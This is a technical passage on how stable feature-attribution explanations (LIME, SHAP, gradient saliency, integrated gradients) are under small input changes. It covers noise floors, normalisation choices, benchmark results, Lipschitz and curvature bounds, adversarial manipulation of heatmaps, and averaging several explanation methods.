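For methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, part of the measured sensitivity comes from the method's randomness. The average distance between repeated runs on the same input is the noise floor. If each of $d$ scores has an independent random error with standard deviation $s$, two runs differ by about $s\sqrt{2d}$. With 100 features and an error of 0.05, the difference is about 0.71, twice the average sensitivity of method A.

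The floor varies a lot between methods and datasets. When Conti and colleagues reran LIME and SHAP on a random forest, LIME's ranking of the top features was at least as reliable as SHAP's on 36% of inputs from a heart disease dataset, 16% from a mobile phone dataset, and none from the diabetes and customer churn datasets.

Using more neighbours doesn't lower the floor, because each new explanation has its own error and the error in the original explanation affects every distance. A simple check is to rerun the method on the unchanged input and report the distance between the two explanations next to the average sensitivity. Subtracting this distance from the average sensitivity would overcorrect, because the squares of independent errors roughly add, not the errors themselves. If the real movement is 0.3 and the floor is 0.4, the measured distance is about 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² +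 0.4²), and subtracting the floor would leave only 0.1.

The evaluator can also fix the random seed, so that the method uses the same random numbers for every input. Identical inputs then get identical explanations, but the measured sensitivity applies only to that seed. A loan applicant who asks for her explanation twice, with a new seed each time, will still see it change.

### Scaling the distances

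Software packages differ in how they scale the result. Captum divides the distance by the length of the original attribution, or by 1 if that length is zero. The attribench library divides each attribution by its largest absolute score. Captum offers only the maximum, so anyone who wants the average has to compute it separately.

Quantus divides one norm by another, but its documentation does not make clear which vector the second norm measures. The documentation also gives conflicting defaults, since the function itself uses uniform noise and does not rescale attributions, while the parameter descriptions list Gaussian noise and rescaling. Reporting only that an experiment used Quantus with default settings therefore does not fully describe it.

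The choice of denominator can affect which method looks more stable. In this example, the original input is Ana's, (4.0, 4.1), which has an l2 length of 5.73, and its only neighbour is Ben's.

| Explanation function | Distance | Divided by the input's length | Divided by the attribution's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.41 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Equal mix of gradient times input and SHAP | 2.83 | 0.49 | 0.89 |

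Gradient saliency is more stable than the mix if we divide by the input's length, but less stable if we divide by the attribution's length. At any one input, dividing by the input's length doesn't change how the methods rank, because every method's raw distance is divided by the same number. Over a whole dataset, it gives extra weight to inputs near zero, which after standardisation are the people closest to average. Dividing by the attribution's length removes the effect of units, but makes the score very large when the original attribution is close to zero.

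The results of Myana and colleagues include such a reversal. On all six models, IDGI had a lower max sensitivity than Blur IG, a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. But when they measured the change in the attribution relative to its length, and the noise relative to the input's length, Blur IG was more stable on all six.

Scaling also accounts for much of ERIG's lead. On ResNet101 under random noise, ERIG was about 8,000 times as stable as integrated gradients by max sensitivity, but only 28 times as stable by the relative measure. ERIG tends to spread its scores over many features, which makes the attribution vector shorter. Splitting an output change evenly over 150,528 features gives a vector 1/388 as long as putting the whole change on one feature. A factor of 28 is still large, and ERIG did about as well as the strongest rival methods in faithfulness tests.

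Myana and colleagues also suggest a substitute that takes less computation and needs no neighbours. It estimates the noise in a single heatmap, partly from how much adjacent pixels differ. Across methods and models, its rank correlation with max sensitivity was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version, but its correlation with the relative measure was only 0.52 or 0.55. Without ERIG, the correlation with the relative measure fell to about 0.2. So the substitute seems to reflect the size of the scores at least as much as their stability.

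### Early results on three datasets

Bhatt and colleagues provided early evidence on how methods compare. The table gives their average sensitivities, with max sensitivities in brackets.

| Explanation function | Adult, radius 2 | Iris, radius 0.2 | MIMIC, radius 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.054 (0.060) | 0.287 (0.310) | 0.005 (0.006) |
| Shapley sampling | 0.168 (0.191) | 0.345 (0.477) | 0.081 (0.083) |
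| Gradient saliency | 0.050 (0.060) | 0.066 (0.068) | 0.028 (0.028) |
| Gradient times input | 0.071 (0.086) | 0.279 (0.298) | 0.050 (0.077) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.017 (0.019) | 0.462 (0.495) | 0.015 (0.019) |
| DeepLIFT | 0.074 (0.074) | 0.820 (0.850) | 0.111 (0.135) |

The top-ranked method differs by dataset. Integrated gradients ranks first on Adult but fifth on Iris, where gradient saliency ranks first, and SHAP ranks first on MIMIC. These results therefore give no general reason to prefer one method.

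The gap between SHAP and Shapley sampling is more informative because both approximate Shapley values, SHAP by fitting a weighted regression and Shapley sampling by averaging over random sets of features. Shapley sampling scored three times as high as SHAP on Adult and 16 times as high on MIMIC. Much of that gap is probably estimation noise, which would be present even if the inputs being compared were identical.

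The maxima are close to the averages, and in two cells they are equal. This could mean that the explanations change by similar amounts for most neighbours, or that many test points had only one or two neighbours.

The radius may matter more than the method. In the same paper's second experiment, SHAP's average sensitivity was 0.16 on Adult with a radius of 1, and 0.47 on MIMIC with a radius of 10. Compared with the first experiment, the radius on Adult was half as large and the score was roughly three times as high, which fits Bhatt and colleagues' remark that sensitivity fell as the radius grew. But on MIMIC, the radius was 2.5 times as large and the score was more than 90 times as high. The two experiments may have differed in other ways, such as scaling, so it's hard to know how much the radius explains these differences.

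### Neighbours with similar outputs

When noise changes the model's prediction, a large change in the explanation may be correct. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, found that very little noise can change the prediction. With uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, the model misclassified about half of the noisy images, and with noise of up to 0.06 it misclassified 85%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, it classified only about 25 of 1,000 images correctly. These figures appear to describe noisy copies of a single image, which may have been close to a decision boundary, so they don't show how common the problem is.

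The definition by Bhatt and colleagues already excludes such neighbours, so the finding counts mainly against versions that drop the same-prediction condition. Quantus does not apply the condition by default, but it has an option to return no score if the prediction changes. If one changed prediction voids the score, an input where 1% of noisy copies change class would have only a 13% chance of keeping its score after 200 draws. The inputs that lose their scores would mostly be near the decision boundary.

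Kiourti and colleagues propose a stricter condition. A neighbour must be close to the original and must also get a similar score for the predicted class:

$$S = \{\, \tilde{x} \mid |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta,\ \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2 \le \rho \,\}.$$

Here $F_y$ is the logit of the predicted class, the model's raw score before it converts scores into probabilities. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average l2 distance between attributions over this set, so it is average sensitivity with a different neighbourhood.

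One method finds neighbours by training a separate generative adversarial network for each image. One part of the network generates images, and the other classifies images as real or generated. The "real" images are about 1,500 copies of the original, so the generator learns to make near-copies. Extra terms in its training objective control the predicted class and the logit. Training takes about 46 seconds for a small photograph and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

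Kiourti and colleagues tested their measure on handwritten digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they compared a well-trained model with one trained for only one or two passes through the data. On the photographs, the two models were 83.9% and 56.9% accurate. Kiourti and colleagues argue that the robustness of an explanation method should not depend on how well the model has learned. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models. The order changed under Bhatt and colleagues' definition of sensitivity. Integrated gradients came last for the well-trained photograph model but fourth for the briefly trained one, and guided backpropagation went from third place to last on the X-rays.

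A ranking that is the same for every model is not necessarily correct, though, since ranking the methods alphabetically would also give the same order every time. A poorly trained model may actually respond to its inputs in a way that makes some methods less stable, and the X-ray comparison by Elangovan and Ting suggests that rankings can depend on the model.

There are also problems with how they apply the definition. They deliberately choose a large tolerance, using $\delta = 5$ for their example images. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 in the predicted class's logit cuts its odds by a factor of about 148, so the model's confidence can change a great deal. They also set no explicit limit on distance, and rely on the copies to keep the generated images close.

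The training objective, as printed, also conflicts with the definition. It penalises a generated image whose logit is less than $\delta$ below the original's, and applies no penalty once the gap reaches $\delta$. With a tolerance of $\delta = 5$, an exact copy gets a penalty of 5, while an image whose logit is 7 lower gets none. The paper's plots show logits within the tolerance, so the formula may be a misprint, or the other terms in the objective may keep the logits close.

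Even a tolerance of zero would keep Ana and Ben as neighbours, because their outputs are equal.

### A benchmark on 32 tabular datasets

Pereira and colleagues used Quantus to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP (the regression version of SHAP) and feature ablation. Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and records the change in output. They explained predictions from logistic regression, random forests and boosted decision trees on 32 datasets, with 20 noisy neighbours per input. They grouped the results into ten bands of model performance, separately for inputs that all three models got right and inputs that all three got wrong. Mean average sensitivity across the 20 groups ranged from 0.12 to 0.45 for LIME, from 0.02 to 0.64 for feature ablation, and from 0.89 to 1.46 for Kernel SHAP.

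They conclude that LIME is generally the most stable. It was clearly more stable than Kernel SHAP but about even with feature ablation, which had a lower mean sensitivity than LIME in ten of the 20 groups.

Part of Kernel SHAP's high sensitivity score probably comes from sampling noise, which makes explanations differ even when the inputs are identical. Kernel SHAP estimated each explanation from 200 samples, but the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776. When there are more features than samples, a regression can't determine the attributions without further assumptions. Feature ablation uses no random sampling, so its score doesn't include this noise.

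Quantus's scores are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether it divides by the attribution's length or the input's. Two unrelated attributions of equal length are typically about 1.41 lengths apart, so if Quantus divides by the attribution's length, Kernel SHAP's highest scores mean that neighbouring explanations were almost unrelated. If it divides by the input's length, the scores can't be read this way, and LIME might score well only because its coefficients are small.

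The noise was bounded between 0.01 and 0.05. Taken literally, this means that every feature was increased, so the test covered only one corner of the neighbourhood. In some groups, LIME's mean average sensitivity was higher than its mean max sensitivity (0.374 against 0.344 in one group). An average can't exceed the maximum when both use the same draws and scaling, so the two measures probably came from separate runs or different settings.

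## Why stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations

Gradient explanations can differ noticeably between nearby inputs even when the model's output barely changes. For methods that remove features, stable outputs guarantee stable explanations only under conditions that are hard to check.

### Two functions that separate the properties

Consider a model with a single feature and the output

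$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(100x).$$

The second term never shifts the output by more than 0.01, so the function looks like a straight line on an ordinary plot. But the function's slope, $1 + \cos(100x)$, swings between 0 and 2. It falls from 2 at $x = 0$ to nearly 0 at $x = 0.031$, while the output rises by only 0.031. With a radius of 0.1 and uniform weights, gradient saliency at $x = 0$ has an average sensitivity of about 1.05, slightly more than the average slope.

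The output of the model $f(x) = 100x$ is far less stable, since the same step of 0.031 changes it by 3.1. But the slope is 100 everywhere, so the average sensitivity of gradient saliency is zero.

A removal method ranks the two models in the opposite order. With one feature and a baseline of zero, SHAP's score is $f(x) - f(0)$, so it changes by exactly as much as the output does.

| Change as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.031 | $x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ | $100x$ |
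|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.031 | 3.1 |
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 0 |
| SHAP, baseline of zero | 0.031 | 3.1 |

### How curvature limits the change in a gradient

A gradient moves quickly where the model curves sharply. With several features, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, $H$, whose entries give the rate at which the slope in one feature changes as another feature moves. Adding up these changes along the straight line from $x$ to a neighbour $z$ gives the whole difference vector:

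$$\nabla f(z) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H\big(x + t(z - x)\big)\,(z - x)\, dt.$$

If the norm of $H$ never exceeds some number $K$ on that line, then

$$\|\nabla f(z) - \nabla f(x)\|_2 \le K\, \|z - x\|_2.$$

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a version of this bound for any path between the two inputs, using the path's length instead of the straight-line distance. Averaged over neighbours, the bound limits the average sensitivity of gradient saliency to at most $K$ times the average distance to a neighbour. $K$ is zero for $100x$ and 100 for the ripple. A step of 0.031 could therefore change the ripple's slope by up to 3.1, and it actually changes it by 2.

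A limit on the model's slope gives only a cruder guarantee. If the model's Lipschitz constant is $L$, no gradient is longer than $L$, so two gradients can't differ by more than $2L$. But this bound doesn't shrink as the two inputs get closer, so a tiny ripple in the model's output can still change the gradient a lot over a short distance.

Dombrowski and colleagues also show which parts of a network determine $K$. For a single layer, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, $K$ is at most $\|w\|^2 \max|\sigma''|$, so doubling the weights can quadruple it. In deeper networks, the bound includes the product of the weight norms across layers. This is the argument for using weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, to stabilise explanations.

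For integrated gradients, both the slope and the curvature matter. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive this bound for the same single layer, with $u$ as the baseline:

$$\|g(z) - g(x)\| \le \Big( \max|\sigma'|\, \|w\| + \tfrac{1}{2} \max|\sigma''|\, \|w\|^2\, \|x - u\| \Big) \|z - x\|.$$

The first term arises because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the baseline, and it remains even if the model has no curvature. For $100x$ with a baseline of zero, the attribution moves by 3.1 over the small step, the same amount as SHAP's.

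### Why gradients jump in ReLU networks

As the input $s$ of a rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes zero, the output stays continuous but the slope jumps from 0 to 1. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into regions and computes a different linear function in each one. The outputs match where two regions meet, but the gradients usually don't. Gradient saliency is therefore constant within a region but usually jumps when the input crosses a border, however small the change in input.

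The derivation needs a gradient without jumps, but a ReLU network's gradient can jump at the boundaries between regions. Setting $K = 0$ because the Hessian is zero inside every region would therefore wrongly imply that the gradient never changes. One way around this is to replace the ReLU with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1 + e^{\beta s})$, a smooth approximation that gets closer to the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$.

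The loan model is a ReLU network with a single border, and Ana and Ben are on opposite sides of it. Replacing the ReLU in $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ with softplus has these effects:

| Unit | Ana's output | Ana's gradient | Distance to Ben's gradient | Curvature bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 3.36 | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 3.97 | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.65 | 0.71 |
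| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 4.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| ReLU | 4.00 | (1, 0) | 1.41 | none |

With $\beta = 1$ the two explanations almost agree, but they explain a model that gives Ana 3.36 instead of 4.00. With $\beta = 100$ the output is right, but the explanations differ as much as before.

The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ does. Dombrowski and colleagues fix this by treating the ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of one. The resulting bound depends only on the network's weights, which theoretically justifies weight decay for ReLU networks too. Smaller weights can shrink the jumps, but no bound of this kind can make them fade as two inputs on opposite sides of a border move closer together.

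### Methods that remove features

SHAP and similar methods don't use slopes. They run the model on versions of the input with some features replaced, and combine the outputs into scores. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, show that the model's own Lipschitz constant $L$ therefore limits how fast the scores can change. For Shapley values the argument has three steps:

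1. Moving from $x$ to $z$ changes each output by at most $L\|z - x\|_2$. This still holds after the method replaces some features with baseline values or with random draws from the data.
2. Each score is an average of differences between two outputs, so it changes by at most $2L\|z - x\|_2$.
3. The l2 length of $d$ such changes is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest of them.

Together these give

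$$\|g(f, z) - g(f, x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\, L\, \|z - x\|_2.$$

The same bound applies to feature ablation. For RISE, which scores a feature by the average output over random subsets that include it, the bound is half as large because each score averages single outputs instead of differences.

The loan model has $L = 1$ and $d = 2$, and Ana and Ben are 0.14 apart in l2 distance, so their SHAP attributions can differ by at most 0.40. Their SHAP attributions are identical, but their gradients differ by 1.41, which is more than the 0.40 limit for SHAP.

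The guarantee is weaker when the method fills in missing features with values that are realistic given the known ones. Changing a known feature then also changes the filled-in values. Lin and colleagues replace the constant $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of the missing features shifts as the known features change. For two standardised Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.99, their formula gives an $M$ of about 5. With outputs between 0 and 1, the constant rises from $L$ to about $L + 10$.

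The proof also needs the model to be smooth everywhere, including at inputs that no real person has. Suppose another bank's model outputs 1 when credit history is exactly zero and income is above 4.05, and 0 otherwise. No real applicant has a credit history of zero, so they all get a prediction of 0, and a test of prediction stability on them would find no instability. But SHAP sets absent features to zero, and it gives Ana (0, 0) and Ben (0.5, −0.5).

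Lin and colleagues describe their bounds as conservative, and they are extremely conservative when there are many features. For a colour image with 150,528 features, $2\sqrt{d}$ is about 776. In their tests on wine-quality data and handwritten digits, stronger weight decay still made Shapley attributions change less when the input changed.

### Early attacks and what followed

The first large demonstrations of unstable explanations used images. Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly, and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by up to 8 brightness steps. The predicted labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 for each of gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Targeted attacks reduced the overlap considerably more. This measure exaggerates the instability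 if many pixels have nearly equal scores, because a slight change can then reshuffle the top 1,000.

One account of why explanations can change while predictions stay stable relies on the Hessian and the number of features. In a one-layer model, an attacker who changes every feature slightly in the worst direction alters the explanation in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 150,528 features, that sum is about 388. In this model, the worst direction for the explanation is also the worst for the prediction, so protecting one would help protect the other. In deeper networks the two directions can be perpendicular, so a defence that covers only the prediction may leave the explanation vulnerable.

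Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two explanations to the network, because gradient saliency correctly measures the slope at both the original image and the altered one. Kiourti and colleagues similarly worry that measures which ignore changes in the output can count the network's weakness as a flaw in the method.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new explanation should look like. In one example they altered a photograph of a dog almost imperceptibly until its heatmap matched that of a cat. Their attack searched for an image $z$ that minimised

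$$\|g(f, z) - h\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(z) - f(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the target heatmap and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to penalise changes in the output. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the vector of outputs was on the order of 0.001. A same-prediction condition would therefore not exclude these images, and neither would a fairly strict limit on the change in output.

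They explain this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, the gradient turns sharply while the output stays constant. The loan model's line of equal outputs is L-shaped, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner between Ana and Ben.

These attacks measure worst-case sensitivity, so they are weak evidence about average sensitivity. The 2020 paper by Dombrowski and colleagues is more relevant because it added random Gaussian noise to small photographs. With noise between 0.5% and 2.5% of the pixel range, accuracy fell mildly, while the correlation between the original and new explanations fell much faster. Weight decay, softplus units and a training penalty on the Hessian each made the explanations more stable, and combining all three helped most.

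Later work has turned from attacks to certificates. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a way to compute a range that must contain every gradient within a given neighbourhood, by tracking intervals instead of single numbers through the network and back. For inputs within 0.04 of Ana in each feature, income is always the lower number, so the gradient must stay at (1, 0). Within 0.2 of her, the range for each of the two slopes is 0 to 1, and the certificate guarantees only that the gradient moves by no more than 1.41. Limiting the largest change in the gradient also limits the average change. The method can also shrink the range during training, and the experiments covered six datasets, from finance to medical images.

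### A guarantee for most pairs of inputs

Few people know the global Lipschitz constant of a real model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, therefore ask for smoothness only at most pairs of inputs. They assume that

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\, |f(x) - f(z)| \le L\|x - z\| \;\big|\; \|x - z\| \le r \,\big] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

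where $x$ and $z$ are random draws from the data. They then define the astuteness of an explanation function as

$$A_{r,\lambda} = \mathbb{P}\big[\, \|g(f, x) - g(f, z)\| \le \lambda \|x - z\| \;\big|\; \|x - z\| \le r \,\big].$$

Astuteness is the share of nearby pairs whose explanations differ by no more than $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs. Method A's attribution moved by 3 times the distance at one neighbour and by an amount equal to the distance at the other, so half of its pairs qualify at $\lambda = 2$. Astuteness doesn't measure how far a pair exceeds the limit. One very large jump in a hundred pairs lowers it by only 0.01, but could make up most of the average sensitivity.

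For SHAP with the l2 norm, Khan and colleagues conclude that astuteness is at least $1 - \beta$ at $\lambda = 2\sqrt{d}\,L$, where $\beta \ge \alpha$. For RISE the factor is $\sqrt{d}\,L$, but they prove this only for a model that is smooth at every pair, in which case astuteness is 1. Lin and colleagues found the same factors.

The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exists because SHAP runs the model on inputs with features set to zero. Khan and colleagues say that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when such inputs are very rare in the data. This condition seems backwards, because the assumption restricts the model's behavior at zeros less when zeros are rarer in the data. The bank model that behaves oddly only at a credit history of zero gives every real applicant the same output, so it meets their assumption with $\alpha = 0$ and $L = 0$. If $\beta$ were also 0, SHAP would have to give everyone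 the same explanation, yet it gives Ana and Ben different ones. The SHAP guarantee holds if the model is also smooth at the inputs SHAP creates.

Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strict limit, a loose limit or no limit on its Lipschitz constant. With the strict limit, the explanations reached an astuteness of 1 at smaller values of $\lambda$ in all cases. This is good evidence that smoother models have more stable removal-based explanations.

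Second, they compared the observed astuteness with the guaranteed minimum for three explanation functions and four kinds of model on seven datasets. The observed value was higher on average in every case, by between 0.003 and 0.761, so the guarantee was often very loose. They also set the radius to the median distance between training points, which is much larger than a slight change in the input and counts half of all pairs as near.

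The bounds were also a poor guide to which method was more stable. RISE's guaranteed factor is half of SHAP's, but RISE was consistently less astute in the experiments. For some methods, stable explanations are not guaranteed however smooth the model is. LIME for tabular data can sort each feature into bins before explaining a prediction, so two almost identical inputs on opposite sides of a bin's edge may receive completely different explanations.

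### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training is the usual way to make predictions more stable. Each step finds the small change to a training input that most increases the model's error, then trains the model on the altered input. Subhash and colleagues conclude from their review that robust models also tend to have more robust explanations. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network had lower sensitivity and infidelity for every explanation method they tried.

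Part of such a gain can be trivial, because a model with flatter outputs has smaller gradients, which have less room to differ. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, avoid this problem by rescaling every attribution to length 1, so that only its direction counts. They searched for the largest change in direction, with a penalty for changing the output. On photographs of ten classes of object, adversarial training cut the average result from 0.61 to 0.21 for ResNet50, a convolutional network. If the penalty was small, this is a drop from about 36 degrees to about 12. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average fell only from 0.11 to 0.08.

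A higher learning rate worked at least as well. It reduced sensitivity to 0.10 for ResNet50 and, with a variant of the method, to 0.07 for the transformer, without the extra computation that adversarial training needs. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that large training steps lead a network to solutions with less curvature, and they prove a version of this under idealised assumptions. Accuracy also rose, from 77% to 83% for ResNet50, so the original learning rate may have been a poor choice. Stability also has to be considered alongside accuracy. In another of their comparisons, replacing the ReLUs with softplus after training reduced ResNet50's sensitivity to 0.00, but it also reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

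Bhusal and colleagues report that adversarial training on three image datasets made heatmaps more similar before and after random noise was added, but worsened relative output stability, the ratio of the explanation's change to the output's change. For gradient saliency, the ratio rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing, from 2.33 to 2.55 on small photographs, and from 2.74 to 2.88 on larger ones. Blurring some of the network's internal feature maps during training brought the ratio back down, but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on the small photographs.

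They interpret the higher ratio as explanations changing even when the output hardly does. But adversarial training is designed to make the output change less, and that alone raises the ratio. If the explanation changes half as much as before and the output a third as much, the ratio rises by 50% although the explanation has become more stable. Adversarial training also made the heatmaps sparser, and the measure exaggerates changes in scores near zero. So the higher ratio doesn't show that average sensitivity got worse. A clearer drawback of adversarial training is that accuracy on the larger photographs fell from 96.3% to 70.8%.

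### Whether stability belongs to the model or the method

Elangovan and Ting argue that the stability of an explanation depends on both the network and the method used to explain it. They compared three chest X-ray classifiers at epoch 8, when only the newly added layers were learning, and at epoch 19, after the earlier layers had been fine-tuned. To keep corrected mistakes from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Which network had the most stable heatmaps depended on whether they were made with LayerCAM or Grad-CAM++.

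They call this a complete reversal, but ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, at 0.519 and 0.383. The study also tested only gradient-based methods, not SHAP or LIME. The overlap score depends partly on how much of the image each heatmap covers. Two unrelated heatmaps typically score about 0.67 if each covers 80% of the image, and about 0.18 if each covers 30%. The size of the highlighted areas could therefore explain some of the difference between the methods.

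The larger limitation is that the model changed and the input didn't, so a heatmap that moves between epochs 8 and 19 may accurately reflect something the network learned. The attention results of Mehrpanah and colleagues are more relevant because they concern changes to the input. Some explanations of transformers use attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes and must sum to one. A higher learning rate made gradient explanations more stable but concentrated the attention weights on fewer parts of the input, which made attention maps easier to shift. The two one-feature models show the same dependence on the explanation method exactly, since gradient saliency and SHAP rank them in opposite orders.

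Stability is still partly a property of the model. A low Lipschitz constant limits how much SHAP, RISE and feature ablation scores can change between similar inputs, and low curvature does the same for gradient saliency. A model with both properties would have stable explanations under any of these methods, if the method computes its scores accurately. Elangovan and Ting come close to accepting this when they recommend DenseNet201 because its scores were nearly the same under both methods.

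They also want medical device makers to name the attribution method when applying for approval, and to revalidate the explanations if they change the method. The loan model supports this request even without the X-ray evidence, because switching from SHAP to gradient saliency would change Ana's and Ben's reasons from identical to opposite.

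## What a weighted average of explanations guarantees

A bank can average the attributions of several methods so that the reasons it gives don't depend on just one. If it uses the same weights for every applicant, the average sensitivity of the averaged attributions is at most the weighted average of the methods' average sensitivities, using those same weights. Bhatt and colleagues proved this for two methods, but two of the three conclusions they drew from it are wrong.

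### The inequality and its proof

Let $g_w = w\, g_1 + (1 - w)\, g_2$ be a convex combination of two explanation functions, with the same weight $w$ at every input. Write $\Delta_1(z) = g_1(z) - g_1(x)$ for the difference vector of $g_1$ at a neighbour $z$, and define $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_w$ in the same way for $g_2$ and the aggregate. If $\mu$ is average sensitivity at $x$, with a norm as the distance, then

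$$\mu(g_w) \le w\, \mu(g_1) + (1 - w)\, \mu(g_2).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. The weights are the same at $x$ and $z$, so the aggregate's difference vector is the weighted average of the two methods' difference vectors: $\Delta_w = w\Delta_1 + (1 - w)\Delta_2$.
2. The triangle inequality gives $\|\Delta_w\| \le \|w\Delta_1\| + \|(1 - w)\Delta_2\|$.
3. Multiplying a vector by a non-negative number multiplies its length by that number, so the right-hand side equals $w\|\Delta_1\| + (1 - w)\|\Delta_2\|$.
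4. This holds at every neighbour, so it still holds after averaging both sides over the neighbourhood.

Method A, from the earlier example, had difference vectors of (0.3, 0) at a neighbour 0.1 away and (0, 0.4) at a neighbour 0.4 away, so its average sensitivity was 0.35. Suppose method B has difference vectors of (−0.1, 0) and (0, 0.5) at the same neighbours, for an average sensitivity of 0.30. An equal mix of the two has difference vectors of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.45), so its average sensitivity is 0.275, which is below the inequality's upper bound of 0.325.

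Bhatt and colleagues assume a uniform distribution over the neighbours in their one-line proof. Step 4 doesn't need this assumption, because averaging with any non-negative weights preserves the inequality. If the near neighbour had a weight of 0.8 and the far one 0.2, method A would score 0.32 and method B 0.18. The equal mix would score 0.17, below its limit of 0.25.

The proof requires every method to have the same neighbours with the same weights. Methods that explain the same model meet this requirement even under the same-prediction condition, since that condition depends only on the model. An evaluator who samples neighbours should use the same sample for each method and for the mixture, because estimates from separate samples can violate the inequality by chance.

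### More methods and other measures

The same steps work for any number of methods. With fixed non-negative weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that sum to one,

$$\mu\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, g_i\Big) \le \sum_{i=1}^m w_i\, \mu(g_i).$$

The right-hand side is the average sensitivity a bank should expect if it picks one method at random, with the weights as probabilities, and uses it for everyone. Averaging the methods' explanations with those fixed weights never gives a higher average sensitivity than that expected value.

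For max sensitivity, the first three steps stay the same and the last one takes a maximum:

$$\max_z \|\Delta_w(z)\| \le \max_z \big( w\|\Delta_1(z)\| + (1 - w)\|\Delta_2(z)\| \big) \le w \max_z \|\Delta_1(z)\| + (1 - w) \max_z \|\Delta_2(z)\|.$$

The last inequality holds because the two methods may have different worst neighbours. Methods A and B both change most at the far neighbour, by 0.4 and 0.5 respectively. The equal mix changes by 0.45 there, which equals the limit.

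The result also holds for the local Lipschitz estimate, which divides each length by the distance to the neighbour before taking the maximum. This estimate is 3 for method A and 1.25 for method B. For the equal mix it is 1.125, well below the limit of 2.125.

### When the two sides are equal

Under the l2 norm, a mixture that uses both methods gains nothing at a neighbour if their difference vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, or if one of the vectors is zero. The two sides of the inequality are equal only if this happens at every neighbour that counts towards the average. At the far neighbour, for example, methods A and B raise the second feature's score by 0.4 and 0.5, and mixing them raises it by 0.45, the plain average. The whole gain comes from the near neighbour, where one method raises the first feature's score and the other lowers it.

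Other norms have looser conditions for equality. Under the l1 norm, there is no gain if no feature's score rises in one method and falls in the other. Under the l-infinity norm, there is no gain if the same feature has the largest change in both methods, in the same direction. For example, suppose one method's difference vector is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an l1 length of 1, an l2 length of 0.71 and an l-infinity length of 0.5. Mixing these methods equally therefore reduces average sensitivity under the l2 and l-infinity norms but not under the l1 norm.

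These conditions concern how the attributions change, not whether they agree. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, blur this distinction in an exact formula for the gain under squared l2 distance. For average sensitivity, the formula should be

$$\mathbb{E}\|\Delta_w\|_2^2 = \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\|\Delta_i\|_2^2 - \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}\|\Delta_i - \Delta_w\|_2^2,$$

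where the last term measures how much the methods' difference vectors vary. In their theorem, the last term instead measures how much the attributions themselves vary at the original input. That is correct for infidelity, which compares every method with the same change in output. But average sensitivity compares each method with its own attribution at the neighbour.

Suppose one method's attribution goes from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0) and another's goes from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The methods emphasize different features, but both attributions move by (0.1, 0), and so does their average, so mixing them doesn't reduce sensitivity. The printed formula would give the equal mix a squared sensitivity of 0.01 − 0.5 = −0.49, which is impossible for a square. With the corrected term, the paper's conclusion that the mixture is at least as good as the weighted average of its parts still holds.

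### The curve for methods A and B

If $w$ is the weight on method A, the mixture's average sensitivity is

$$\mu(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( |0.4w - 0.1| + 0.5 - 0.1w \big).$$

| Weight on A | Change at near neighbour | Change at far neighbour | Average sensitivity | Limit from the inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (B alone) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.2375 | 0.3125 |
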